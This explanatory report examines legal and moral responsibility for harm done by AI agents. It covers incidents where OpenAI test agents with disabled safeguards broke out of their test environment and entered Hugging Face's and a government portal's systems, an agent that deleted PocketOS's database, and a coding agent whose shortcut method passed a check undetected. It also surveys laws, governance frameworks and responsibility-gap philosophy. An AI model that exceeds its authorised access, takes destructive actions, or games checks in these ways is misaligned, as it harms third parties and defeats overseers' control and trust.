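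By the standard for reviewers, the people who could have changed the outcome were those who approved the tests. They could have kept more safeguards on or delayed the tests until the isolation was stronger, and there had been warning signs at OpenAI since May. Nobody was sitting beside the machine with a second or two to act, as Rafaela Vasquez was. This may be why the public was angry at OpenAI and its "rogue" agents rather than at an individual employee.

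### The dispute over "rogue"

Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), a statement on the American congressman's website, describes OpenAI's models as having gone "rogue". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, objects to this kind of language. On 25 September he said he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. In his view an agent is a tool, and whoever instructs it answers for the result. He added that when people later examined the logs, they found that the systems had been doing what they were instructed to do.

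The companies' disclosures seem to contradict Ferguson. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) summarises them as examples of agents "going beyond human instructions". CNA's report of his own speech calls the access to other organisations' data "unintended and unauthorized".

Both descriptions can be true, because an instruction usually gives a goal and leaves out most of the means. A courier told to deliver a parcel by noon might do so by cutting through a stranger's garden, which his employer never asked him to do. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". It also quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis of the intrusion, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A log of such a test would show a human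 instruction and, later, a break-in that no human had requested.

Ferguson's comparison with a tool is therefore incomplete. A person who swings a hammer chooses where it lands, but OpenAI's staff did not choose Hugging Face as a target. His conclusion about who should answer still holds, because a developer that reports its agents do things nobody asked for has a reason to contain them better, just as an employer who knows that couriers take short cuts has a reason to give them a route. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads Ferguson's complaint as a charge that companies use humanlike language to shield themselves. The word "rogue" may shield them in the eyes of some observers, since people in Carro and Lagnado's experiment blamed the user much less when the AI had chosen the means.

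Ferguson's principle is harder to apply when a customer gives the instruction. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews, partly because the order penalised a developer for what other people might do with a general tool. That fits his later view, since the customer would be the one asking for fake reviews. But PocketOS also instructed its agent, and nobody there wanted the database deleted. If the person who gives the task is always responsible, Jer Crane would be responsible for the whole loss, although he knew far less about how the model and the tool might behave than the companies that made them.

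### Intent and carelessness

According to Lieu's website, a human who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. When an agent does it, it is hard to find a person who had the necessary state of mind. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in his account of Senate testimony by Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove the offence unless some of them also meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

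Ohm considers civil hacking law just as poorly suited to agents. The Act carries both civil and criminal penalties, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* explains, so a company suing under it could run into the same requirement. But many civil claims, including negligence, do not require intent or knowledge. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether a careful company would have reduced the safeguards without isolating the models more securely. OpenAI's admission about early signals could hurt its defence on that question. But American courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion.

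The first suit over Hugging Face makes the claim that is harder to prove. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, claiming that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Wilful blindness resembles the "conscious avoidance" that Judge Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca*, where a lawyer suspected that his cases were fake and avoided finding out. A warning sign that nobody understood at the time is weaker evidence than such a suspicion. LASST's case would be stronger if internal messages showed that someone at OpenAI recognised the danger in May and chose not to look further.

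As further evidence, it alleges that OpenAI chose to disable the agents' cyber guardrails, give them tasks they could not solve as intended and leave them without careful supervision. A laboratory measuring how well a model can hack has a reason to turn off its refusals. But that makes it more important to isolate the test, and the people who turned off the refusals did so knowingly.

Australian ministers want to deal with the problem of intent by creating a new offence. HeadTopics reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November, including a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. According to Știrile ProTV, it would apply to a developer whose model does harm if the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the company took poor precautions, rather than that it planned a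 break-in. The government also intends to require companies to report such incidents promptly, and those that do can expect some protection from penalties. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory disclosure.

OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare intrusion itself. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but it also says there was no criminal investigation because the police had received no formal report of a crime. The legality of the intrusion is therefore untested.

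### California bars one defence

A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when a plaintiff alleges that an AI system harmed them. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the wording and describes how LASST relies on it.

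The rule covers developers, deployers and users alike, so none of them can shift the blame for harm to the software. It does not decide how much each should pay. Defendants can still dispute causation, blame another party or argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened. That last argument is close to the one the statute forbids, that the agent acted by itself, but it may still be a defence. Each published incident weakens it, because a developer whose agents escape from a test in 2027 will find it hard to call the event unforeseeable.

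AB 316 also only removes a defence, so LASST must still prove the rest of its claim. LASST alleges a breach of a computer crime law that requires knowing access, and the statute's wording does not attribute knowledge to an employee because of what an agent did. LASST must also show that it suffered harm. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, and LASST's claimed loss is that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident (ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). OpenAI calls the hack "a serious incident" and the suit "completely without merit". It can consistently hold both positions, because a company can accept that it did something wrong and still deny that this plaintiff has a claim.

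### An airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal reached a similar result without a special statute. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

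Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Moffatt could have found the mistake by following the link, but it was not his job to review the airline's software.

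The decision settles, at least for that dispute, who is responsible to the customer when a deployer's system gives wrong information. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The decision does not address whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from whoever supplied the chatbot, or who is responsible when an agent's actions affect a third party. Moffatt was dealing with Air Canada, but the staff of the Medicare portal had no dealings with OpenAI's agent until it took their files.

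### What the European directive leaves out

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability on manufacturers of defective software. An injured person therefore doesn't have to show what the developer's engineers knew or intended. A deployer that only uses the software is not its manufacturer, but it can become one by substantially modifying the product or selling it under its own name. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

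Only natural persons can claim under these rules, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The rules exclude property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If an agent wiped a family's photographs, the family might recover the cost of restoring them. PocketOS could not claim for the loss of its booking records, and the building firm in the earlier example could not recover its 38,000 euros, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

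The directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face or the Australian government either, even if the intrusions had happened in Europe after December. Both are organisations, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident was mainly caused by an internal research model, which it had not put on the market. Such organisations have to rely on contracts, negligence and other national law, where carelessness usually matters again.

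### Relative fault in Colorado

Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, divides liability between developers and deployers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it does so by relative fault in discrimination cases where a covered automated system materially influenced an important decision. A company that bought a biased hiring tool could thus argue that the tool's maker was mostly at fault, and the maker could reply that the company had used the tool in a way it had warned against.

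The provision gives no fixed percentages, and it does not cover break-ins or deleted databases. It also leaves open what happens if one of the companies cannot pay. Suppose a court puts a rejected applicant's loss at 100,000 dollars and assigns 70 per cent of the fault to a bankrupt developer and 30 per cent to the deployer. If each party owes only its own share, the applicant gets 30,000 dollars from the deployer. If they are jointly liable, the applicant can collect all 100,000 from the deployer, which then has a worthless claim against the developer.

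Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They found that mock jurors often shifted the software's share of the fault to the user or the victim, and joint liability would let the victim recover more despite this. It could be hard on a careless user who has little of the fault but a lot of money. This is less of a worry between a developer and a deployer because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, companies can agree in advance by contract how to share such losses, though a small customer that clicks through standard terms has much less chance to bargain.

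### Investigations and suits since October

The FTC has begun to act on its chairman's view. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and two weeks later it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Ferguson has suggested that its power to pursue companies for hiding data breaches could extend to AI developers. Under that theory, the offence would be the company's failure to disclose an incident, so the agency would not have to settle whether an agent was "rogue". The 30 days before OpenAI emailed Canberra are an example of such silence, although an American agency may have little power over notice to a foreign government.

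On 12 November a group of non-profits, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, and it cites both the intrusions and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). Those warnings may help show that the companies foresaw some danger, but a chief executive's fear that AI could destroy civilisation doesn't show that his staff expected a particular test to reach a particular company's servers.

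Eight American states also sued OpenAI in October, but over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Florida has asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Neither LASST's suit nor the November one comes from Hugging Face or the Australian government, and both ask the court to order the companies to change how they behave in future. A court could grant such an order without deciding what OpenAI owes the organisations its agents broke into.

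## Naming a human owner for each agent in an organisation

A court can hold a company liable for what its agent did without identifying the employee in charge of it. Someone in the company still has to decide what the agent may do, notice when it goes wrong and switch it off. Singapore's government and Microsoft both advise organisations to decide who is accountable for each agent, but they differ on whether the accountable party must be a person.

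### Singapore's framework

Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework at Davos in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

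IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity in a central register and tying that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A register could therefore follow this advice without naming any person. This leeway is practical, since an agent may start several short-lived sub-agents for one task, and naming a person for each would be pointless. But a chain of supervising agents has to end with a human, because the agents have nothing to lose.

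IMDA suggests dividing duties within an organisation among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and how problems reach senior staff. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and security teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses. Employees who use the agents attend training, follow the rules and report faults. None of the listed duties includes stopping a running agent, although elsewhere IMDA advises having a procedure for taking agents offline. A company that only copied the list would therefore not know whom to call when an agent misbehaves.

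One of IMDA's examples comes closer to naming an owner. The accounting firm PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, and a "use case owner" answers for the application's responsible use and for making sure people oversee it. Other teams advise on risk and maintain the software, and staff must review a draft before using it.

When another company supplies part of the system, IMDA recommends a contract that covers security, performance and data protection. The organisation should also ask for technical controls, such as logs of what the agent did and keys that work only for particular purposes. If the supplier cannot provide them, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent less access. A key limited to particular purposes would have protected PocketOS's database. But a small customer can rarely negotiate with its hosting company, so restricting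 the agent's access is often the only part of this advice it can follow.

IMDA also wants a human to approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, such as making a payment or opening a database outside its normal work. If the approver cannot be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

Dayos, an automation company, used similar criteria to sort its internal IT requests. Its agent handles 60 per cent of them, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. If engineers had to approve all the agent's work, 1,000 requests a month would give them 900 proposals to review. Under this system they would have 300,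 so they could spend three times as long on each in the same working hours.

### One agent from creation to retirement

Many organisations use Microsoft's Entra to manage their employees' accounts and permissions. Entra Agent ID does the same for agents and divides what most people would call ownership into two roles. An "owner" manages the agent's technical side. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* describes a "sponsor" as the human user accountable for the agent's lifecycle and access. Every agent must have a sponsor at creation, but an owner is optional and can be another piece of software.

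| Action | Owner | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's credentials and settings | Yes | No |
| Switch the agent off | Yes | Yes |
| Switch it back on | Yes | No |
| Delete it in a way that others can undo | Yes | Yes |
| Restore it, or delete it permanently | Yes | No |

Until September 2026, Microsoft's documentation said that sponsors could also switch agents back on, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026).

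Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. A developer creates the agent's identity in Microsoft's system from a template called a blueprint. If he names no sponsor, the system generally makes him the sponsor, even if he knows nothing about refunds. In this case, he names the head of the refunds team.

The agent needs access to the payment system. It can request access through its software, the sponsor can request it on the agent's behalf, or an administrator can grant it directly. When the access is about to expire, the sponsor receives a notice and can ask for an extension, which needs fresh approval. This check is well designed because the agent loses access if the sponsor does nothing.

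If the refund agent starts reading employee records, Entra may flag this as unfamiliar behaviour in a report on risky agents, but only people with certain security roles can open that report. It names the agent's sponsor, the head of refunds, but doesn't itself alert her. Microsoft expects sponsors to help judge whether an agent's behaviour is normal, so somebody has to call her, because the security analyst who sees the warning may not know whether a refund agent has any reason to read those records. The report also relies on analysis after the event, which would have been too late for PocketOS.

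Once the head of refunds knows, she can switch the agent off from her own account page. Administrators can disable every agent made from the same blueprint, or block all agents in the organisation. Microsoft warns that blocking all agents could break some of its products and push teams towards less transparent kinds of account.

Someone without technical knowledge can stop an agent, but only an owner or administrator can restart it, even if the alarm turns out to be false. This is safer because it prevents that person from putting a compromised agent back to work. But it also means they have to wait for someone else to restart the agent after a false alarm, so they may hesitate to stop it if hundreds of customers are waiting.

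When an agent's sponsor leaves the company, the sponsorship passes automatically to her manager, according to Microsoft's management guide. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* adds that nobody is told unless the organisation has set up notifications. Without them, the agent keeps its permissions and the manager does not know about the sponsorship. The guidance calls this "orphaned accountability". A third Microsoft page lists the transfer among the tasks that an administrator can add to a workflow, which suggests that it may not be automatic, so a company would be wise to test what happens when a sponsor leaves. By the standard for reviewers, a manager who does not know about the sponsorship is accountable only formally.

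Naming several sponsors for an agent reduces the risk of losing the only one who knows about it. Entra allows up to 100 sponsors per agent, including up to five groups, and every member of those groups has a sponsor's powers. But when forty people share the job, each may put in less effort, an effect known as social loafing. Naming one sponsor and a deputy seems safer.

Entra can also retire agents that nobody uses. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* describes a trial feature that notifies the owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Since owners are optional, the notice may reach nobody unless an administrator has named a fallback recipient. The policy applies only to idle agents, but an orphaned agent that is still issuing refunds can do more harm.

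A second trial feature can require agents to be reconfirmed periodically. A company could do something similar by writing to every sponsor to ask what their agent does and whether the business still needs it. If the company has 400 agents and the sponsors of 60 reply that they have never heard of theirs, those 60 have no effective owner, even though the directory lists a sponsor for every agent.

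### Reasonable steps

Britain's Senior Managers regime for financial firms is a precedent from work that people delegate to other people. A named manager is responsible for an area of the business, but when something goes wrong there, the manager is judged on whether they took reasonable steps to prevent it.

Suppose the refund agent pays the same fraudster 500 times. A company that judged the head of refunds by the result alone would blame her whatever she had done. Under a reasonable-steps test, it would ask whether she had capped the refunds the agent could pay without approval, whether anyone had checked a sample of its decisions, and what she had done when the first complaint arrived. She would not have to explain why she missed one bad refund among thousands.

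Some of these steps can take effect before the agent does anything. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits, so the director has real control over the run without having to watch it. The agent has no access to employees' bank details, which the hardware holds separately. At the building firm in the earlier example, an agent designed like this could not have copied an account number from an email.

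A manager who expects to be judged by a reasonable-steps test may collect policies and approvals that prove her diligence without making the agent any safer. A senior manager can be expected to have staff and a budget, but an agent's sponsor may be a team leader with neither. The steps that are reasonable for the sponsor depend on the resources the company has given her.

### Responsible without the means

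In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the Data & Society institute, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that policymakers and the makers of agents treat users as a safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job. They say overseers need to know what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control how it works, and be able to step in before a failure becomes serious. The agents they observed neglected knowledge and visibility and mostly offered ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, perhaps because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

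Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on routine analyses. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was meant to calculate an average for each fly and then combine them, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The result would have given an owner with a stop button no reason to press it, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

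Reviewing the steps is slow, though. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading that exchange would take half an hour at 240 words a minute. Someone who owned 20 such systems, each doing one task a day, would need ten hours a day to read the logs.

The laboratory differs from a company because its researchers were experts whose purpose was to find the agents' mistakes, and they could rerun a task when something looked wrong. Even they nearly missed a faulty method, so a busy team leader would probably miss one. The fieldwork did not follow named owners in a business, so it provides no evidence of how often companies punish people for failures they could not prevent. The report relies on Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone to describe that danger.

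### What an owner needs in order to stop an agent

One reply is that an owner who has the power and budget to stop an agent is not a scapegoat. Passi and Singh would largely agree, since they recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records or require it to repeat a task. They also want those people to have time, training and staff for the work. An owner who has this authority and support but leaves a failing agent running deserves blame.

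The reply is more convincing for decisions about how to use an agent than for the agent's individual actions. It is fair to hold the head of refunds responsible for letting the agent pay up to 500 euros without approval, because she could have chosen a lower limit at any time. It is fair to hold her responsible for a particular wrong refund only if she had a realistic chance of finding it.

That chance depends on how much time she has for checking. Suppose the agent handles 6,000 requests a week and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, and each takes five minutes to check. With five hours a week, she can check 60 requests chosen at random. If she recognises every mistake she sees, the chance that she finds none in four weeks is less than 1 per cent. With half an hour a week, she can check only six, and that chance rises to about 62 per cent, so the company will probably learn about the problem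 from its customers.

Once she finds a problem, what she can do about it depends partly on money. Six thousand customers a week will still want an answer if she switches the agent off. If handling a request by hand also takes five minutes, that is 500 hours of work a week, or about 13 full-time employees. If the company let those employees go when the agent arrived, she can stop the agent for an afternoon but hardly for a month. It would be cheaper to keep it running and have people approve only the larger refunds. In Entra, though, a sponsor cannot change the agent's settings, so she would have to persuade its owner or an administrator to make that change.

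## Whether responsibility can be handed over with the work

The head of refunds in the earlier example let her agent pay up to 500 euros without asking anyone. If she had given that authority to a new employee, he would have taken on some responsibility for using it well. Philosophers disagree about who, if anyone, bears that responsibility when the delegate is a machine, and about whether it is wrong to delegate to something one cannot check.

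### What a human delegate takes on

Suppose the new employee pays a refund he knows is fraudulent. He is to blame, because he understood the rules and could have refused. His manager may be to blame too, perhaps because she ignored a complaint about him the week before. As in the Uber crash, one person's blame does not reduce the other's. Delegating work to a person therefore normally makes that person responsible too, while everyone who was already responsible remains so.

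An AI agent can do the employee's work without becoming responsible for it. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, distinguishes several levels of agency. A simple agent pursues a goal in response to its surroundings, and a more advanced one also follows rules, or works under someone who can stop it. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its conduct and either defend that conduct or change it. Nyholm thought self-driving cars had reached every level except responsible agency.

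Language models can produce a fluent defence or apology on request, but, as with PocketOS's agent, that does not show that they can answer for anything. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues more fundamentally that robots cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires, because they are engineered. If that is right, delegating work to an agent does not add anyone who is responsible for it, and the dispute is over whether the people involved are still responsible enough.

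### Matthias's argument from control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can be held responsible for behaviour they could not predict. He started from how people assign responsibility for ordinary devices. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. The user learns how a device will behave from its operating manual, or from common knowledge in the case of a candle, and this transfers control over the device from the maker to the user.

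His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own behaviour, so its maker cannot predict what it will do and no manual can tell the user.
3. Neither the maker nor the user therefore has enough control over some of the things it does.
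4. Nobody can justly be held responsible for those things.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Society therefore faces a growing responsibility gap. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The system has to experiment to improve, so occasional mistakes are part of how it works.

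The models behind today's AI agents usually do not learn in this way during a task, but users still cannot predict everything an agent will do, partly because its behaviour depends on the files, emails and websites it comes across. The second premise therefore still holds in a modified form. The first is more doubtful, partly because Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Under strict product liability, a maker can owe compensation for a defect it could not have foreseen, so a lack of control does not by itself create a gap in the law.

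### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. The argument has five premises:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
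2. The programmers are not responsible if they were not negligent, because a truly autonomous system can make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the order to deploy the weapon did not determine which targets it chose.
4. The machine is not responsible, because holding something responsible requires being able to punish it, and a machine cannot suffer.
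5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.

Using such weapons would therefore be unethical. An army could still hold the commander responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would risk punishing officers for things they could not control.

He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to be held responsible for what they do. He accepts that the commander is responsible when a weapon is merely inaccurate, as long-range artillery is. His argument applies only to weapons that choose for themselves in some stronger sense. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* likewise says that the argument's credibility depends on how autonomous the robots are.

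Sparrow thinks that having a human approve each attack does not remove the problem. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile, without time to check whether the computer is right. The manager who approves 30 batches of payments a day is in a similar position.

The first premise is much more convincing for killing than for office work. Relatives of the dead soldiers are owed an explanation from someone who can be held to account. But people accept that a company may install a lift even if no particular person would deserve blame for some of its breakdowns. So even if Sparrow is right about weapons, his conclusion does not apply to agents that pay refunds or edit code.

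Critics also dispute the fourth premise. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues against the objection that an autonomous weapon would leave nobody to punish. But even if punishing a machine made sense, it would not compensate a customer or give a company a reason to keep backups.

### Responsibility for a risk

The most direct reply comes from Himmelreich (2019), who accepts in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that responsibility requires control but argues that the commander did control something important. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if they could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen in any of them without the order.

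By this definition, a commander who sends out a drone to find its own targets does not control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in a slightly different situation the drone might have chosen another target or none. But the commander controls whether there is a drone in the area that might bomb someone. Himmelreich calls this a "probabilistic outcome" and argues that controlling it is enough to meet the control condition.

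He supports this with the case of a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills exactly one of two people. The killer does not control which one dies, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason. Most people who delegate do not have the killer's bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends a team to save an injured climber, knowing that it is dangerous. The rescue fails, and the climber and a rescuer die. The leader must be able to explain why the risk was worth taking, but may not deserve any blame.

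This reply also shows why Matthias is wrong to claim that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not help to settle who is responsible. His reason is that the figure cannot guarantee that a particular lift will not fail. But someone who installs a lift knowing its failure rate also knows what risk they are imposing on its users, and can be asked to justify it.

Sparrow could object that this makes the commander responsible for the wrong thing. The dead soldiers' families want someone to answer for the killings, but Himmelreich offers them someone who answers for taking a risk. The objection has some force, because a commander who carelessly deploys an unreliable weapon has not done the same thing as one who orders a massacre, and should not receive the same punishment. But it does not follow that nobody is responsible, and a commander needs a better justification for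 using a weapon that is less predictable.

Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who had a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon. Likewise, if the head of refunds has to use her agent on terms her employer has fixed, whoever set those terms is responsible for the risk.

### The adult, the child and the bank

Nyholm rejects a different assumption in the argument, that the machine acts independently. He says that self-driving cars and military robots work towards goals that people set, and that people supervise them and can stop or modify them. He compares this to a bank robbery in which a child carries the gun and does most of the work while an adult supervises, and the adult is clearly the one to hold responsible.

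Nyholm uses the example of an adult and a child robbing a bank to argue that responsibility stays with the adult, whereas Sparrow used children to argue that it can disappear. The example helps Nyholm's case partly because the adult wants the bank robbed and the child does what the adult wants. Most cases in which an AI agent causes harm are more like a robbery in which the child unexpectedly shoots a customer. Many people would still blame the adult, but for giving a child a gun and taking him into a bank. That supports Himmelreich's point about risk more than the idea that the two were collaborating.

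Nyholm himself makes that point with a simpler case. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous machine that behaves at random can be responsible for harm they could not predict. The Zurich students who punished players for delegating to a computerised die seem to have partly agreed.

To decide which human is most responsible, Nyholm suggests asking:

- Who is supervising and controlling the machine?
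- Who can start it, take over from it or stop it?
- Whose preferences determine how it behaves?
- Who is best placed to observe what it does?
- Who understands, at least broadly, how it works?

For a commercial AI agent, these questions may have different answers. The customer starts the agent and can usually stop it. The developer knows more about how the model behaves, and the maker of the surrounding tool decides which commands need approval. Nyholm describes a similar split for cars, where the passenger chooses the destination and the manufacturer decides how the car gets there. He leaves open how to divide responsibility between the two.

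Himmelreich also accepts that a real responsibility gap could open if people lost control of a machine and could not turn it off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face come closer to this than a refund agent does, because OpenAI did not notice for about a week. But on his account, the people who approved the test can be responsible for the risk they took, even if no one could have stopped the agents later.

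### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. But they think a person of sufficiently high standing could fill the gap by voluntarily accepting "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. On their view, a person can fairly be held responsible for a machine's choices without having controlled them.

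The proposal deals well with Sparrow's worry about treating officers unfairly, since a general who freely agreed to answer for the weapons can hardly complain afterwards. It resembles the Linux rule that a contributor takes full responsibility for code that an agent wrote. But agreeing to bear the consequences does not help the general know what the weapon will do. By the standard for reviewers, the general would be truly accountable only if also given the information and the power to refuse or restrict deployment. The requirement of high standing matters because organisations might otherwise pick someone expendable to sign.

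### One gap or four

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow noticed only one of several problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a harm | An avoidable crash involving an automated driving system that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
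| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | A doctor who cannot explain an AI-based diagnosis to her patient |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI system, which is harder to scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to meet it | Engineers or managers who consider only the technical benefits |

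They also argue that the problem is older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies and companies already caused harms to which many people contributed a little, with no individual clearly deserving the blame. AI can make this worse by involving more companies and making decisions harder to explain.

The distinction is useful because the gaps need different remedies. Compulsory insurance could pay the victims of a car crash, but it wouldn't help a doctor explain her diagnosis. Software that displays the reasons for its output might help the doctor, provided her clinic gives her enough time with each patient to read them. A government could require its suppliers to open their records to auditors, and a company could give named managers the duty and the budget to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", the belief that a single technical or legal fix is enough.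 They favour designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control".

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the reasons the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects. To test how much these conditions affect blame, researchers told participants about a hospital AI system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who died.

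In the first experiment, with 260 people, participants held the nurse who operated the system about as responsible when she could only step in if necessary as when she had to authorise every decision. They held her much less responsible when humans had given up control once the system was running. In the second, with 520 people, participants held the hospital's IT staff and board more responsible if the system failed the two conditions, but did not rate the nurse significantly differently. People might therefore blame her as much when the system is badly designed as when it is well designed. This is a reason to decide in advance what an operator should answer for instead of relying on how people react after a death.

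### Rare, harmless or welcome

Other philosophers think Matthias and Sparrow exaggerate the danger. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, Köhler and colleagues argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps, because someone usually took too little care in designing, choosing or supervising the system. The Uber crash fits this argument well, since both the safety driver and the company had ignored obvious risks.

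In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard points out that holding someone responsible can mean demanding an explanation or getting them to behave differently, as well as blaming or punishing them. He thinks these practices are flexible enough to include new technology, so he rejects the step from "there is nobody to punish" to "there is nobody to hold responsible". His argument works better for the people around an agent than for the agent itself. A company can correct its software, but calling this "holding the software responsible" may distract from the people who decide whether to correct it.

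In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not said clearly enough when these gaps occur, and have not shown that a gap would be so bad. He directs the second point at Sparrow's premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. It also counts against Matthias's assumption that a gap would threaten morality and the law.

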